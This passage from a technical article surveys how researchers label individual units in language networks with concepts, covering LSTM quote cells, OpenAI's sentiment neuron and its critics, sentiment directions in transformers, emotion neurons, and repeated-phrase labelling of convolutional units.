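# Labelling individual units of language networks with concepts before GPT-4-class explainers

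## Units, activations and concept labels in language networks

Neuron-level interpretation is the study of what individual numbers inside a neural network respond to. A network that processes text turns every word or character into long vectors of numbers, and since about 2015 researchers have tried to name single positions in those vectors, called units or neurons. For example, the number at one position rises inside quotation marks, and the number at another rises on words for food. To find these names, researchers read the text on which a number is highest, train small classifiers on the numbers, or switch a number off and measure how much worse the network performs. Work up to 2022 found, for example, a unit that tracks sentiment in product reviews and convolutional units that match phrases repeated across a corpus. In 2023, researchers began using the language model GPT-4 to write free-form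 descriptions of neurons in an older model, GPT-2.

### Units and activations

A unit, or neuron, is one dimension of a network's internal representation. Its activation is the number it outputs for a given input, or for one position in that input, and the meaning of that number depends on the architecture. In their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) use "neuron" just as broadly, for a single output dimension of any component.

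A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads text from left to right and carries a vector of memory cells along with it. At step $t$ a single cell changes as follows:

$$c_t = f_t \, c_{t-1} + i_t \, g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the content of the cell and $g_t$ is a candidate for new content, between −1 and 1. The other three symbols are gates with values between 0 and 1: the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much old content stays, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate enters, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell reaches the rest of the network. Take the sentence *She said "come in" quietly* and an invented cell that tracks quotation. Its activations, measured as $\tanh(c_t)$, might run like this:

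| She | said | " | come | in | " | quietly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At the opening mark, the input gate goes to 1 and the candidate is 0.9, so the cell holds 0.9, and tanh(0.9) is about 0.72. On *come* and *in*, the forget gate stays at 1 and the input gate at 0, so the content doesn't change. The closing mark sends the forget gate to 0 and the cell empties, though real cells rarely behave this cleanly.

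A convolutional text model slides filters, which are sets of weights, along the text, covering a few words at a time. At each position, the model multiplies the word vectors in the window by the filter's weights, sums the products, and usually replaces a negative sum with zero. The outputs of one filter form a channel, which is the unit. With a window of three, the seven positions above give five activations, one for each run of three neighbouring positions. Each activation of a first-layer unit depends only on the words in its window, so the unit could not stay high through a long quotation. Units in deeper layers cover wider stretches of text.

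Transformers, the architecture behind BERT and the GPT models, process all positions in parallel. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions, then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. The BERT base model has 768 units in the output of each layer and 64 in the output of each attention head. The term "MLP neuron" refers instead to one of the intermediate numbers inside the feed-forward network. Attention in BERT runs in both directions, so the activation on *come* can depend on *quietly*, three positions later. In GPT-2, the activation depends only on the word itself and the text before it.

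### Concepts and the two directions of search

A concept is a group of inputs that share a nameable property, such as a word, a phrase, a part of speech or a sentiment. Sajjad and colleagues define it slightly more narrowly, as a group of words that share a linguistic property. Their examples are words ending in "ed", gerunds and names of cities. A concept label is a concept from a fixed or extracted vocabulary that a researcher or a program assigns to a unit, without a language model writing the description. For concepts that apply to whole sentences, researchers must first combine the activations over the words, for instance by averaging them.

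One word belongs to many concepts at once. In the survey's example sentence, about Obama receiving Netanyahu in the capital, the word "receives" ends in "s", is a third-person present-tense verb and begins a verb phrase. A unit whose activation peaks on "receives" could be labelled with any of these concepts or with the word itself, so choosing between the labels requires checking how the unit responds to other words.

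Researchers either start from a unit and look for the concept it responds to (concept search), or start from a concept and look for the units that respond to it (neuron search). The same scores of association between units and concepts can often be used for both, and the boundary is not strict. Sajjad and colleagues classify the work of Mu and Andreas as neuron search, although it produces a logical formula for each neuron.

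The survey divides the methods into five classes. Four of them compare as follows, with the corpus-based class split by direction of search:

| Class | Starts from | A person reads the text | Needs annotated text | Tied to the network's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visualization | unit | yes | no | no |
| Corpus-based, concept search | unit | in the manual version | no | no |
| Corpus-based, neuron search | concept | no | yes | no |
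| Probing | concept | no | yes | no |
| Causation-based | concept or output class | no | no | yes |

The fifth class contains miscellaneous methods, including clustering units with similar activations and generating artificial text that strongly activates a unit. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to predict a labelled property, such as whether a word is a noun. A linear probe assigns each unit a weight, and the researcher ranks the units by the size of their weights. The main causation-based method is ablation, which means fixing a unit's activation, usually at zero, and measuring how the network's output changes.

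### Reading activations by hand

People assigned the earliest of these labels by looking at coloured text. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and in the source code of the Linux kernel (about 6.2 million). They coloured each character by the activation of one cell and looked for cells with an obvious pattern. One cell's activation started high on each line and decayed slowly until the next newline, in effect tracking line length. Others switched on inside quotes, comments or the parentheses after an "if", and one cell's activation rose with the depth of indentation in the code.

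The quote cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters. This is surprising because training passed error signals back through only 100 characters, so no single signal could have linked the two ends of the quotation. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first develop on shorter passages and then generalise to longer ones. The examples show that a network can learn cells like these from real text, which was in doubt at the time. They give little evidence of how common such cells are, because the paper presents only a selection and doesn't count them or score how well each one fits its name.

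Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, interpreted units more systematically. Their network, Imaginet, has two pathways built from gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM. Both take image captions as input. The Visual pathway predicts features of the image that the caption describes, and the Textual pathway predicts the next word. The researchers ran a corpus of captions through the network and recorded each unit's activation at every word position. For each unit, they kept the 20 positions with the highest activations and read the three or five words of context around each.

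Some patterns were easy to name. The top contexts of one Visual unit all involved home electronics: phones, remotes, camera parts and cables. One Textual unit combined grammar and meaning, peaking where a word for a vehicle came before a verb of motion, as in "other cars driving". But two readers might well give different names to another Textual unit, whose top contexts included "tennis court waiting" and "cooked and ready".

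Kádár and colleagues also plotted activations word by word for some units, which could change the apparent label. One Visual unit that at first looked like a food unit is better described as responding to a second food item in the same scene. In a caption that mentioned broccoli on a plate with potatoes, its activation was modest on "broccoli", fell on "on a", rose again at "plate" and was highest on "potatoes". The unit's top 20 contexts fit this description, since they all contain several foods.

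In an early neuron search in the same preprint, Kádár and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict each word's grammatical role from the unit activations and the surrounding words. Because the classifier already had the words as input, a large weight on a unit suggests that the unit adds information beyond word identity. For each role, they took the five units with the largest weights and read the contexts that activated them most. A unit for possessives was most active on "his", "her" and "their", and a unit for numerals on "two" and "three".

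Reading 20 contexts is quick for one unit but impractical for every unit in a large network. BERT base has 12 layers of 768 outputs, or 9,216 units excluding the neurons inside the MLPs, so 20 contexts for each comes to 184,320 snippets of text. Researchers therefore shortlisted units, for example those with unusually high or low variance, and left the rest of the network unexamined. Sajjad and colleagues raise other objections: the judgement is subjective, a unit with several unrelated roles (a polysemantic unit) is hard to interpret, the method misses concepts spread over groups of units, and some units show no pattern a person can recognise.

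Kádár and colleagues themselves moved away from it. The version of their paper that appeared in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in 2017 no longer has the tables of top-20 contexts. It relies on mutual information, a measure of how much a unit's activation tells about the context in which it occurs:

$$I(A;C) = \sum_{a}\sum_{c} p(a,c)\,\log\frac{p(a,c)}{p(a)\,p(c)}$$

Here $A$ is the activation, sorted into bins that each hold 5% of the values, and $C$ is the context, for example a run of three grammatical roles. The score is zero when activation and context are independent. Kádár and colleagues picked the highest-scoring unit in each network and printed its top five contexts, but people still named the patterns.

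### Four claims that a label can make

Calling a unit a "quotation unit" can mean that it fires on quoted text, that it fires on little else, that a classifier can tell from its activation whether a word is inside quotes, or that the network uses it to make predictions. Evidence for one of these claims may provide no support for another.

Suppose a corpus has 100 quoted passages and 400 passages in parentheses, and a unit's activation exceeds some threshold on 95 of the quotations and all 400 of the parentheses. The unit fires on 95% of the quotations, but they account for only 95 of its 495 firings, about 19%. If quotations activate it slightly more strongly than parentheses do, all of the top 20 contexts will be quotations, and a reader will confidently but wrongly label it a quotation unit. Top-activating text is evidence only about a unit's highest activations. Sajjad and colleagues cite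 a real example of a label that was too narrow. Poerner, Roth and Schütze took a unit that concept search had labelled "horse racing", generated new text that activated it strongly, and found that it responded to racing in general.

Checking the second claim requires text without the concept. A common measure is selectivity, which compares a unit's average activation on text with the concept to its average on text without it. An average can still hide a few strong responses to something unrelated.

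Being able to read a concept from a unit with a classifier, or probe, is a looser criterion than either kind of firing, because low and negative activations also carry information. The survey describes a unit that Bau and colleagues found in a translation network, which is positive on present-tense verbs and negative on past-tense ones. The contexts that activate it most would show only the present tense, while a probe could recover both. However, a probe may learn the task from its training examples and rely little on structure already in the network. Its success also depends on the comparison text. The invented unit above separates quotations from plain prose quite well but barely separates them from parentheses.

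Testing the last claim, that the network uses the unit, requires an intervention. Karpathy and colleagues did not ablate single cells, but they compared their LSTM with a 20-gram model, which predicts each character from the 20 before it. The LSTM did much better on characters that depend on distant text, such as closing brackets and newlines. On closing braces in the Linux code, its advantage was slight when the opening brace was within 20 characters, grew up to a distance of about 60, and then slowly shrank. So the network as a whole carries such information forward and uses it to predict, but the comparison doesn't show whether it does so through the cells in the pictures. Ablation could test this by holding the quote cell at zero and measuring the probability of a closing quotation mark.

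Even then a negative result would be hard to interpret, because other units may carry the same information. *LSTMVis* (2016), a paper on a tool for viewing LSTM states, gives a controlled example using an LSTM with two layers of 300 units that learned an artificial language of digits and nested parentheses. When the researchers selected a stretch at the deepest level of nesting, several units appeared to follow the pattern together. Zeroing one of them might change nothing if the others still provide the same information. Researchers could test groups of units instead, but a single BERT layer already contains 294,528 pairs, and Sajjad and colleagues note that the general search over combinations is computationally intractable. Researchers therefore use approximations, such as clustering similar units and ablating each cluster as a whole.

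## The sentiment unit in a network trained on product reviews

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (April 2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever of OpenAI described a network trained on Amazon reviews in which a single unit tracked whether the text was positive or negative. They used this unit alone as a sentiment classifier, and also fixed its value while the network generated new reviews. Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), found that a classifier does almost as well without the unit. These findings can both be true because a network can hold the same information in many units.

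### Training the network

The network was trained only to predict the next byte of a review. In English text, a byte is almost always a single character. Radford and colleagues suspected that earlier general-purpose text representations did poorly on sentiment because of their training text. For example, skip-thought vectors came from a network trained on books, and novels have little in common with reviews of consumer goods. They therefore trained their network on 82 million Amazon reviews from 1996 to 2014, about 38 billion bytes. It was unclear beforehand whether predicting bytes would lead a network to represent anything as abstract as sentiment.

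The network had a single layer of 4,096 units in a multiplicative LSTM, a variant in which the current character changes how the previous state feeds into the gates. Training took one pass through the data and about a month on four graphics cards. The finished network reached 1.12 bits per byte, which means it gave the correct next byte a geometric mean probability of about 46%.

To turn a text into a set of features, Radford and colleagues ran the network over it from a blank state and took the tanh of each cell's content after the last byte. This gives 4,096 numbers between −1 and 1. They then trained a logistic regression on texts with sentiment labels:

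$$p(\text{positive} \mid x) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{j=1}^{4096} w_j x_j\Big)$$

Here $x_j$ is the activation of unit $j$, $w_j$ is its weight, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. The network stayed fixed, so only $w_j$ and $b$ came from labelled data.

This simple classifier scored 91.8% on the binary version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of single sentences from movie reviews. The previous best, 90.2%, came from an ensemble of 30 models. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the announcement that accompanied the paper, the classifier needed 11 labelled sentences to match a convolutional network trained on 6,920, and 232 to match the ensemble.

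### How a penalty on weights exposed the unit

The researchers didn't find the unit by reading text. They found it through the L1 penalty that they had added to the classifier, which makes large weights costly:

$$\min_{w,b}\; -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

The first term measures how badly the classifier fits the labels $y_i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on the weights. A unit gets a nonzero weight only if that weight improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty, so most weights end up at exactly zero.

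Suppose that one unit is at 0.8 on positive texts and −0.8 on negative ones, while another is at 0.2 and −0.2. Both identify the sentiment perfectly. To reach a sum of 2 on positive texts, the classifier can give the stronger unit a weight of 2.5 or the weaker unit a weight of 10. The L1 penalty is four times smaller for the stronger unit, so the classifier gives the weaker unit a weight of zero even though it carries the same information. An L1 penalty is therefore good at finding one clear unit, but it is a poor way to learn whether other units could replace it.

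In the real classifier, the penalty left surprisingly few units in use, and one of them stood out. Radford and colleagues looked at how that unit behaved on text only afterwards, so the discovery came from a neuron search. Starting from labelled data guards against seeing a pattern that isn't there, but it also limits the search to units for concepts that somebody has already annotated.

On full-length IMDB movie reviews, the distribution of the unit's final activations had two separate peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this one value classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. The best method at the time, trained for the task with labelled and unlabelled reviews, reached 94.09%.

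Radford and colleagues also picked six reviews at random from 100 high-contrast ones and coloured each character by the unit's activation. Words like "best" and "horrendous" shifted the activation sharply, but it also changed in places without emotional words. In a sentence about something that "got lost in the film", the activation fell after "lost" and further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" has no sentiment of its own. The network seems to revise its estimate of sentiment when a phrase or sentence is complete.

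The unit is much less surprising given that the network was trained to predict what comes next in a review. Whether the reviewer is happy affects the wording, so an estimate of sentiment helps with prediction throughout the review. This doesn't explain why a single unit holds the estimate. Radford and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's gates may be responsible, since they act on each cell separately and so may favour storing one thing per cell, but they call the question open.

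### Where the representation stops working

The network's advantage shrank on text less like Amazon reviews. On the Yelp dataset, with 598,000 reviews of businesses, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, then rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labels grew ten-thousandfold. Its final accuracy was 95.22%, below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used the 500,000 most common sequences of up to five words.

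Radford and colleagues offer several reasons. Yelp reviewers care about hospitality and location, which hardly matter in product reviews. Yelp reviews are also longer than a single sentence, and a network that reads byte by byte may mostly retain the last few sentences. Finally, adding more labels improves a linear classifier on fixed features only up to a point.

The results were weaker still on a task that compares the meanings of sentences from image and video captions. The network's similarity scores had a correlation of 0.792 with human ratings, compared with 0.868 for a network designed to follow sentence structure. These tests used all 4,096 units, so they don't measure the sentiment unit directly, but they suggest that the label "sentiment" is safest for text that resembles product reviews.

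### Generating reviews with the unit fixed

A network that predicts the next byte can generate text if a program repeatedly samples a byte from its predictions and feeds that byte back in. Radford and colleagues generated text this way while overwriting the sentiment unit with either +1 or −1 at every step. The other 4,095 units changed as usual.

The paper prints five random samples generated with the unit set to +1 and five with it set to −1. The positive samples include an enthusiastic review of a hammock and a satisfied one of a replacement cord. The negative samples include a complaint about a blank package and a waste of money. Some samples fit their setting poorly. One positive sample is a nearly meaningless text about a newsletter and is hard to call positive. A negative sample opens with "Great little item" before describing trouble attaching it to a crib, and another calls its product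 great and then broken.

All the negative samples contain something negative, but several also contain praise. Radford and colleagues suggest this reflects the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. Another possible cause is that the other units also hold sentiment information. Praise at the start of a sample would then leave traces in those units that could counteract the fixed unit.

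Unlike a classifier, this experiment provides evidence that changing the unit changes what the network outputs. But the paper gives no ratings for a larger set of samples, so there is no success rate to compare with ordinary generation. The experiment also puts the network in an unusual state by holding the unit at the end of its range for hundreds of characters. It shows that the unit can steer the text, but not how much the network relies on it when reading a normal review. Ablating the unit would test this, but neither Radford and colleagues nor Donnelly and Roegiest report how much worse the network predicts real reviews without it.

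### Removing the unit from the classifier

Donnelly and Roegiest, of Kira Systems in Toronto, wanted to know how much of the network's information about sentiment was in the unit. They used OpenAI's released weights and also trained their own copy of the network. Their copy also developed a strongly predictive sentiment unit, but with the opposite sign, so high values indicated negative text. Nvidia had seen the same reversal in its own copy. The unit was therefore not an accident of a single training run, though its sign seems arbitrary.

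With the released weights, they trained logistic regressions on three sets of features: all units, all units except the sentiment unit, and the sentiment unit alone. They tested them on SST, on two other sets of short reviews (MR for movies and CR for products), and on IMDB. The accuracies were as follows, in percent:

| Features | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
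| Sentiment unit removed | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points. On SST, accuracy rose by 0.11 points, or about two sentences in the test set. Donnelly and Roegiest conclude that the unit can hinder a classifier, but this gain is too small to support that. It is safer to conclude that the unit makes almost no difference when the other 4,095 are available.

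The bottom row shows that the sentiment unit alone is less than one point behind the full set on IMDB, much as Radford and colleagues reported, but about three points behind on the three sets of short reviews. Their published comparison of one unit with all units used the dataset on which the single unit does best.

Donnelly and Roegiest then asked how many other units it takes to replace the sentiment unit. They removed units one at a time, starting with those that had the largest weights in the full SST classifier. Accuracy fell to the level of the sentiment unit alone only when about 100 units remained, and then dropped steeply. They also trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 randomly chosen units. Most of them did better than the sentiment unit alone, whose score fell in the lower tail of the distribution. A random set of 100 units includes the sentiment unit only about 2.4% of the time,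 so its presence can't explain this result.

### Sufficient and necessary units

A unit is sufficient for reading out a concept if a classifier given only that unit does about as well as one given every unit. It is necessary if a classifier given all the other units does clearly worse. The sentiment unit is nearly sufficient, especially on IMDB, but not necessary.

Many weak units can together predict sentiment as well as one strong unit. If 100 units each indicated the correct sentiment in 56% of reviews, with independent errors, a majority vote among them would be right about 89% of the time, which is roughly the accuracy of the sentiment unit alone on SST. These numbers are only an illustration, because real units make overlapping errors and a logistic regression weights them instead of counting votes.

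Mutual information, the measure that Kádár and colleagues used to pick out units, makes the distinction exact. Let $Y$ be the sentiment of a review, $U$ the sentiment unit and $R$ all the remaining units:

$$I(Y;U,R) = I(Y;U) + I(Y;R \mid U)$$

The last term, $I(Y;R \mid U)$, is the information that the remaining units add once the sentiment unit is known. Radford and colleagues found that using all units improved accuracy on IMDB by only 0.58 points, which suggests that this term is small. They concluded that one number represents almost all of the network's information about sentiment, and OpenAI repeated this in its announcement. But even when $I(Y;R \mid U)$ is close to zero, $I(Y;R)$, the information in the remaining units by themselves, can be large, and Donnelly and Roegiest showed that it is. The sentiment unit therefore contains nearly all of the network's information about sentiment,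 but most of that information is also present in the other units.

Donnelly and Roegiest's "ablation" also differs from switching off a unit inside the network. They deleted a column from the classifier's input and trained a new classifier, which could shift its weights to other units. The network itself kept running with the unit in place. Their result therefore concerns where information is available and doesn't show which units the network uses to predict the next character. Of the four claims that a label can imply, they tested only whether a classifier can read out the concept.

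### What the end of a text does to the label

Donnelly and Roegiest also tested the choice to represent a text by the network's state after its last byte. They added the word "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of each test review and compared two kinds of features: the final state, and the average of the states over the whole text. For the much longer IMDB reviews, they tried both one and ten added words. All of these classifiers used the full set of units. The table gives their accuracy in percent:

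| Test text | Final state | Average over the text |
|---|---|---|
| SST, unchanged | 91.76 | 88.03 |
| SST plus a positive word | 52.17 | 89.13 |
| SST plus a negative word | 72.16 | 89.02 |
| IMDB, unchanged | 92.28 | 92.82 |
| IMDB plus ten positive words | 50.30 | 89.73 |
| IMDB plus ten negative words | 53.17 | 92.68 |

Adding one word to short reviews lowered the final-state classifier's accuracy to near 50%, which is what it would get by calling almost every review positive or almost every review negative. On IMDB, adding one word lowered accuracy by less than two points, but adding ten words had the same effect as adding one on SST. The averaged features were much more stable but less accurate on unchanged short reviews.

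Radford and colleagues describe the sentiment unit as tracking the local sentiment of a review as the network reads. It should therefore respond to "Terrible" at the end of a glowing review, since the next words are likely to be negative. The problem comes from treating the unit's last value as the sentiment of the whole review. "Sentiment of the most recent text" is a more accurate label than "sentiment of the review", although the two usually agree on ordinary reviews.

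### Sentiment as a direction

In transformers, researchers have found sentiment in combinations of units. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied the residual stream of GPT-2 and Pythia models, which is the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. They looked for a direction $d$ of length 1 such that the product

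$$s = a \cdot d = \sum_j a_j d_j$$

is high for positive words and low for negative ones, where $a$ is the residual stream at one word. A single sentiment unit is the special case in which all but one of the entries of $d$ are zero.

Tigges and colleagues found the sentiment direction from short template sentences about movies, using about 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives. Five different methods gave similar directions. As they had expected, none was confined to a few units. An LSTM's gates act on each unit separately, but nothing in the residual stream does, so there is no particular reason for a concept to line up with a single unit.

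Switching off single units can easily miss a concept represented by a direction across several units. For example, if two units have activations $a = (3, 1)$ and sentiment lies along the direction $d = (0.6, 0.8)$, the sentiment score is $3 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2.6$. Setting the first unit to zero leaves a score of 0.8. Subtracting the component along $d$ gives $a - 2.6\,d = (1.44, -1.08)$, which has a score of zero even though both units are still active.

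Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) ablated the sentiment direction in Pythia-2.8b in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, the published version of this work. From SST, they used only sentences that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy began at 100%. Replacing the component along the sentiment direction with its average, at every word and in every layer, reduced accuracy to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Doing the same with random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. On IMDB reviews, ablating the sentiment direction reduced accuracy from 100% to 57%.

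These drops are far larger than any in the deletion experiment, but the two tests measure different things. Tigges and colleagues changed the model's internal state and measured the effect on its own answers, without training a new classifier on what was left. They showed that the model depends on the direction when it answers, but a new classifier might still recover some sentiment from the rest of the vector.

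The model also stores sentiment information at words and punctuation marks that express no sentiment themselves. Ablating the direction only at commas lowered accuracy on SST to 82%, nearly half the drop caused by ablating it at every position. Anyone checking top-activating text for a sentiment label would take a comma for a false positive, even though the model uses the information stored there.

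Individual units still contribute to sentiment, but their labels are narrower. In the 2023 preprint, Tigges and colleagues list some MLP neurons in GPT-2 small whose outputs align strongly with the sentiment direction. One is active on "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate", and another on "but" after "not bad". These few examples, picked for their strong alignment, suggest that a broad concept like sentiment can be built from units that each handle one kind of phrase.

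### Emotion neurons in newer models

Since 2025, several groups have extended the search from positive and negative sentiment to particular emotions, and from one unit to large sets. *Lost in Activations* (Singh, De Clercq and Lefever, 2026) examined a multilingual model trained to classify emotions in English and tested on four other languages. Many units varied moderately with joy, while a few varied sharply with sadness. The study is purely correlational, and the model classified emotions poorly, scoring between 0.35 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Its units may therefore be weak evidence of how a more accurate model represents emotions.

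Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, did test for necessity. They ran Llama-3.1 models on synthetic dialogues labelled with six emotions and recorded how often each MLP neuron was active for each emotion. They then turned these frequencies into shares $\hat P_{u,e}$ that add up to 1 for each neuron $u$ and computed the entropy:

$$H_u = -\sum_e \hat P_{u,e} \log \hat P_{u,e}$$

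The entropy is zero for a neuron that is active for only one emotion and highest for one that is equally active for all six. Lee and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. These neurons are specialised but not necessarily important, because a neuron that is active on very few words can still have low entropy.

Lee and colleagues labelled 1,598 neurons for disgust in the model with 8 billion parameters. Masking these cut the model's accuracy on disgust from 96.11% to 37.22%. Masking the happiness neurons changed almost nothing, and masking the anger neurons slightly improved accuracy on anger. Lee and colleagues warn that the model may still have neurons for an emotion when masking has no effect, since other neurons may compensate. The warning is reasonable, but it makes the labels hard to refute, because compensation can always be used to explain why accuracy didn't drop.

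The result for disgust may also depend on the text. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, applied a similar entropy method to the same 8-billion-parameter model, using different dialogues. Setting the selected neurons to zero raised accuracy for five of the six emotions, including disgust, by 3.47 points. They too suspect that the model has redundant neurons.

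A later, gentler intervention weakens neurons without switching them off. It selects them by the difference between their average activations on target sentences and on other sentences. It lowered accuracy on all six emotions, by 8 to 14 points. However, the procedure adjusts itself on development data whenever accuracy fails to fall, so it is partly designed to produce a drop. The drop did carry over to test data and to other datasets. Applying the same tuning to randomly chosen neurons would show how much of the drop is specific to the labelled neurons.

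How researchers measure the effect also matters. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) measures an emotion score inside the model by projecting its activations onto a direction for each emotion. Zeroing the two to four top-ranked neurons in each layer lowered this score sharply, and zeroing up to 128 lowered it only a little more. A few neurons per layer therefore account for most of the effect on the score, but this doesn't establish that the model would make more mistakes about emotions without them.

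Deactivating neurons labelled with an emotion is a more specific test of the label when recognition of other emotions is also measured. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports this test on three models that process speech. Deactivating the neurons selected for one emotion harmed recognition of it and left the others largely intact, while amplifying them pushed the models' answers towards that emotion. General damage to a model would lower accuracy on all emotions, so this selective loss is better evidence for the labels than a drop on the target emotion would be without the comparison.

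## Matching convolutional units to repeated phrases

The searches for the sentiment unit and the emotion neurons started from a concept that somebody had already annotated. *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs* (Na, Choe and colleagues, 2019) started from the units instead. Its program labels every channel of a convolutional network with words, parts of words and phrases from the training text. It needs no annotated concepts, and it replaces the work of reading contexts and thinking of names that Kádár and colleagues did themselves. To compare candidate labels, the program repeats each one until it fills a sentence, such as "law law law law", and records how active the channel is on that text. The method can label tens of thousands of units this way, but much of the doubt about it comes from using artificial text that nobody would write.

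### From top sentences to three concepts

The networks take text as a sequence of characters. A channel has a separate activation at each position, so the method first averages these over the sentence:

$$a_u(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{\ell} A_u^{\ell}(s)$$

Here $A_u^{\ell}(s)$ is the activation of unit $u$ at position $\ell$ of sentence $s$, and $Z$ is the number of positions. A unit scores highly on a sentence if it is active in many places, while one sharp peak in a long sentence counts for little. The program then labels each unit in five steps:

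1. It runs all the training sentences through the network and keeps the 10 with the highest average activation.
2. It splits these sentences into candidate concepts. A parser finds the words and phrases, and a second tool splits words into morphemes, their smallest meaningful parts. *John hit the balls* gives the four words, the phrases "the balls" and "hit the balls", the whole sentence, and the morphemes "ball" and "s".
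3. It repeats each candidate until the text is as long as the average training sentence. "The ball" becomes "the ball the ball the ball" and so on.
4. It runs each repeated text through the network and records the unit's average activation.
5. It keeps the three candidates with the highest activations as the unit's label.

Na and colleagues call the activation in step 4 the degree of alignment (DoA) between a concept $c$ and a unit:

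$$\mathrm{DoA}_{u,c} = a_u(r_c)$$

where $r_c$ is the text made by repeating $c$.

Unit 108 has the label "legal, law, legislative". Four of the five top sentences the paper prints for it contain one of these words, for example "This should be guaranteed by law." The fifth, about the safety of animal feed, contains none of them. Either the unit responds to something broader, such as regulation, or many weak responses in that sentence add up to a high average.

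Unit 711 has the label "should, would, not, can", one word more than the usual three. All five of its printed sentences contain at least one of these words. One also contains "must", another modal verb, which the label leaves out. The program returns only a list of words, so a reader still has to decide that the list means "modal verbs and negation".

Because the networks take characters as input, spelling could explain part of both labels. "Legal" and "legislative" start with the same three letters, and "should" and "would" end with the same four. But spelling can hardly explain why "not" appears with "would", and it explains even less about the label "sure, know, aware", given to a unit in the last encoder layer of a translation network. These words are related in meaning but spelled differently, and "know" is a verb while the other two are adjectives. Such examples suggest that some units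 respond to meaning, although Na and colleagues chose which examples to show.

### Why the program repeats the candidates

Na and colleagues tried four other scores and rejected them all because long phrases won too easily. One was pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a unit and a concept occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{pmi}(u,c) = \log\frac{p(u,c)}{p(u)\,p(c)}$$

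In their version, $p(u,c)$ is the share of the unit's top sentences that contain the concept, $p(c)$ is the share of all training sentences that contain it, and $p(u)$ is the same for every candidate. The ranking therefore depends on $p(u,c)/p(c)$. Suppose "law" appears in 1,000 of 100,000 training sentences, including 8 of the unit's top 10. Its ratio is 0.8/0.01 = 80. A long phrase that appears once in the whole corpus, in one of the top 10 sentences, has a ratio of 0.1/0.00001 = 10,000, so it ranks above "law" because it is rare. Na and colleagues noticed the problem because long phrases ranked highest even in early layers, where a unit receives too few characters to recognise them.

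They also tried occlusion, which replaces a candidate with meaningless characters and measures how far the unit's activation falls. However, replacing the whole phrase "hit the ball" also removes "hit", so the longer candidate can get a larger score even when the unit responds only to the verb.

The third option was inclusion selectivity, which scores a candidate by the unit's average activation on all the training sentences that contain it. A long phrase may occur in only one sentence. Because candidates come from the unit's top 10 sentences, that phrase's average is very high. "Law" also occurs in many sentences that activate the unit less, which lower its average. A large enough corpus would contain every phrase often enough to give a fair average, but Na and colleagues consider this unrealistic.

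Finally, they tried giving the network each candidate only once. Activations rose with input length, so long candidates again had an advantage. This is slightly surprising, since the score averages over positions. It may be because units in deeper layers take input from wide stretches of text, so a single short word leaves most of their window empty.

Repetition gives all candidates the same length, which removes the advantage of long phrases. Suppose a unit looks at one word at a time and is active only on "law", with an activation of 1.0. Its average activation per word is 1.0 for "law" repeated, 0.5 for "the law" and about 0.33 for "under the law". A phrase can rank first only if the unit responds more strongly to the combination than to any of its parts, so a phrase label is more informative than it would be under the rejected scores. Sajjad and colleagues consider the method useful for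 units that respond to fixed phrases and idioms, which single-word labels would miss.

### Selectivity and its four test sets

To check the labels, Na and colleagues measured each unit's selectivity:

$$\mathrm{Sel}_u = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\max_{s \in S} a_u(s) - \min_{s \in S} a_u(s)}$$

The denominator is the range of the unit's activations over the training sentences $S$. The average $\mu_-$ always comes from training sentences that contain none of the unit's three concepts. For $\mu_+$, Na and colleagues used four different sets of text:

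| Test set | Text used for $\mu_+$ | Mean selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Replicate | each concept, repeated to the average sentence length | highest, by a clear margin |
| One instance | each concept once, with no other text | in between |
| Inclusion | training sentences that contain at least one of the concepts | in between |
| Random | randomly chosen training sentences | lowest |

The order was the same on every dataset. Keeping one, five or ten concepts per unit instead of three made little difference to it.

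The replicate result is partly circular, because the program picks the three candidates whose repeated text activates the unit most, and the test then measures how strongly that same text activates it. Ten sentences of 20 words contain up to 200 different words, plus phrases and morphemes, so the best three candidates will score well even if the unit has no clear concept.

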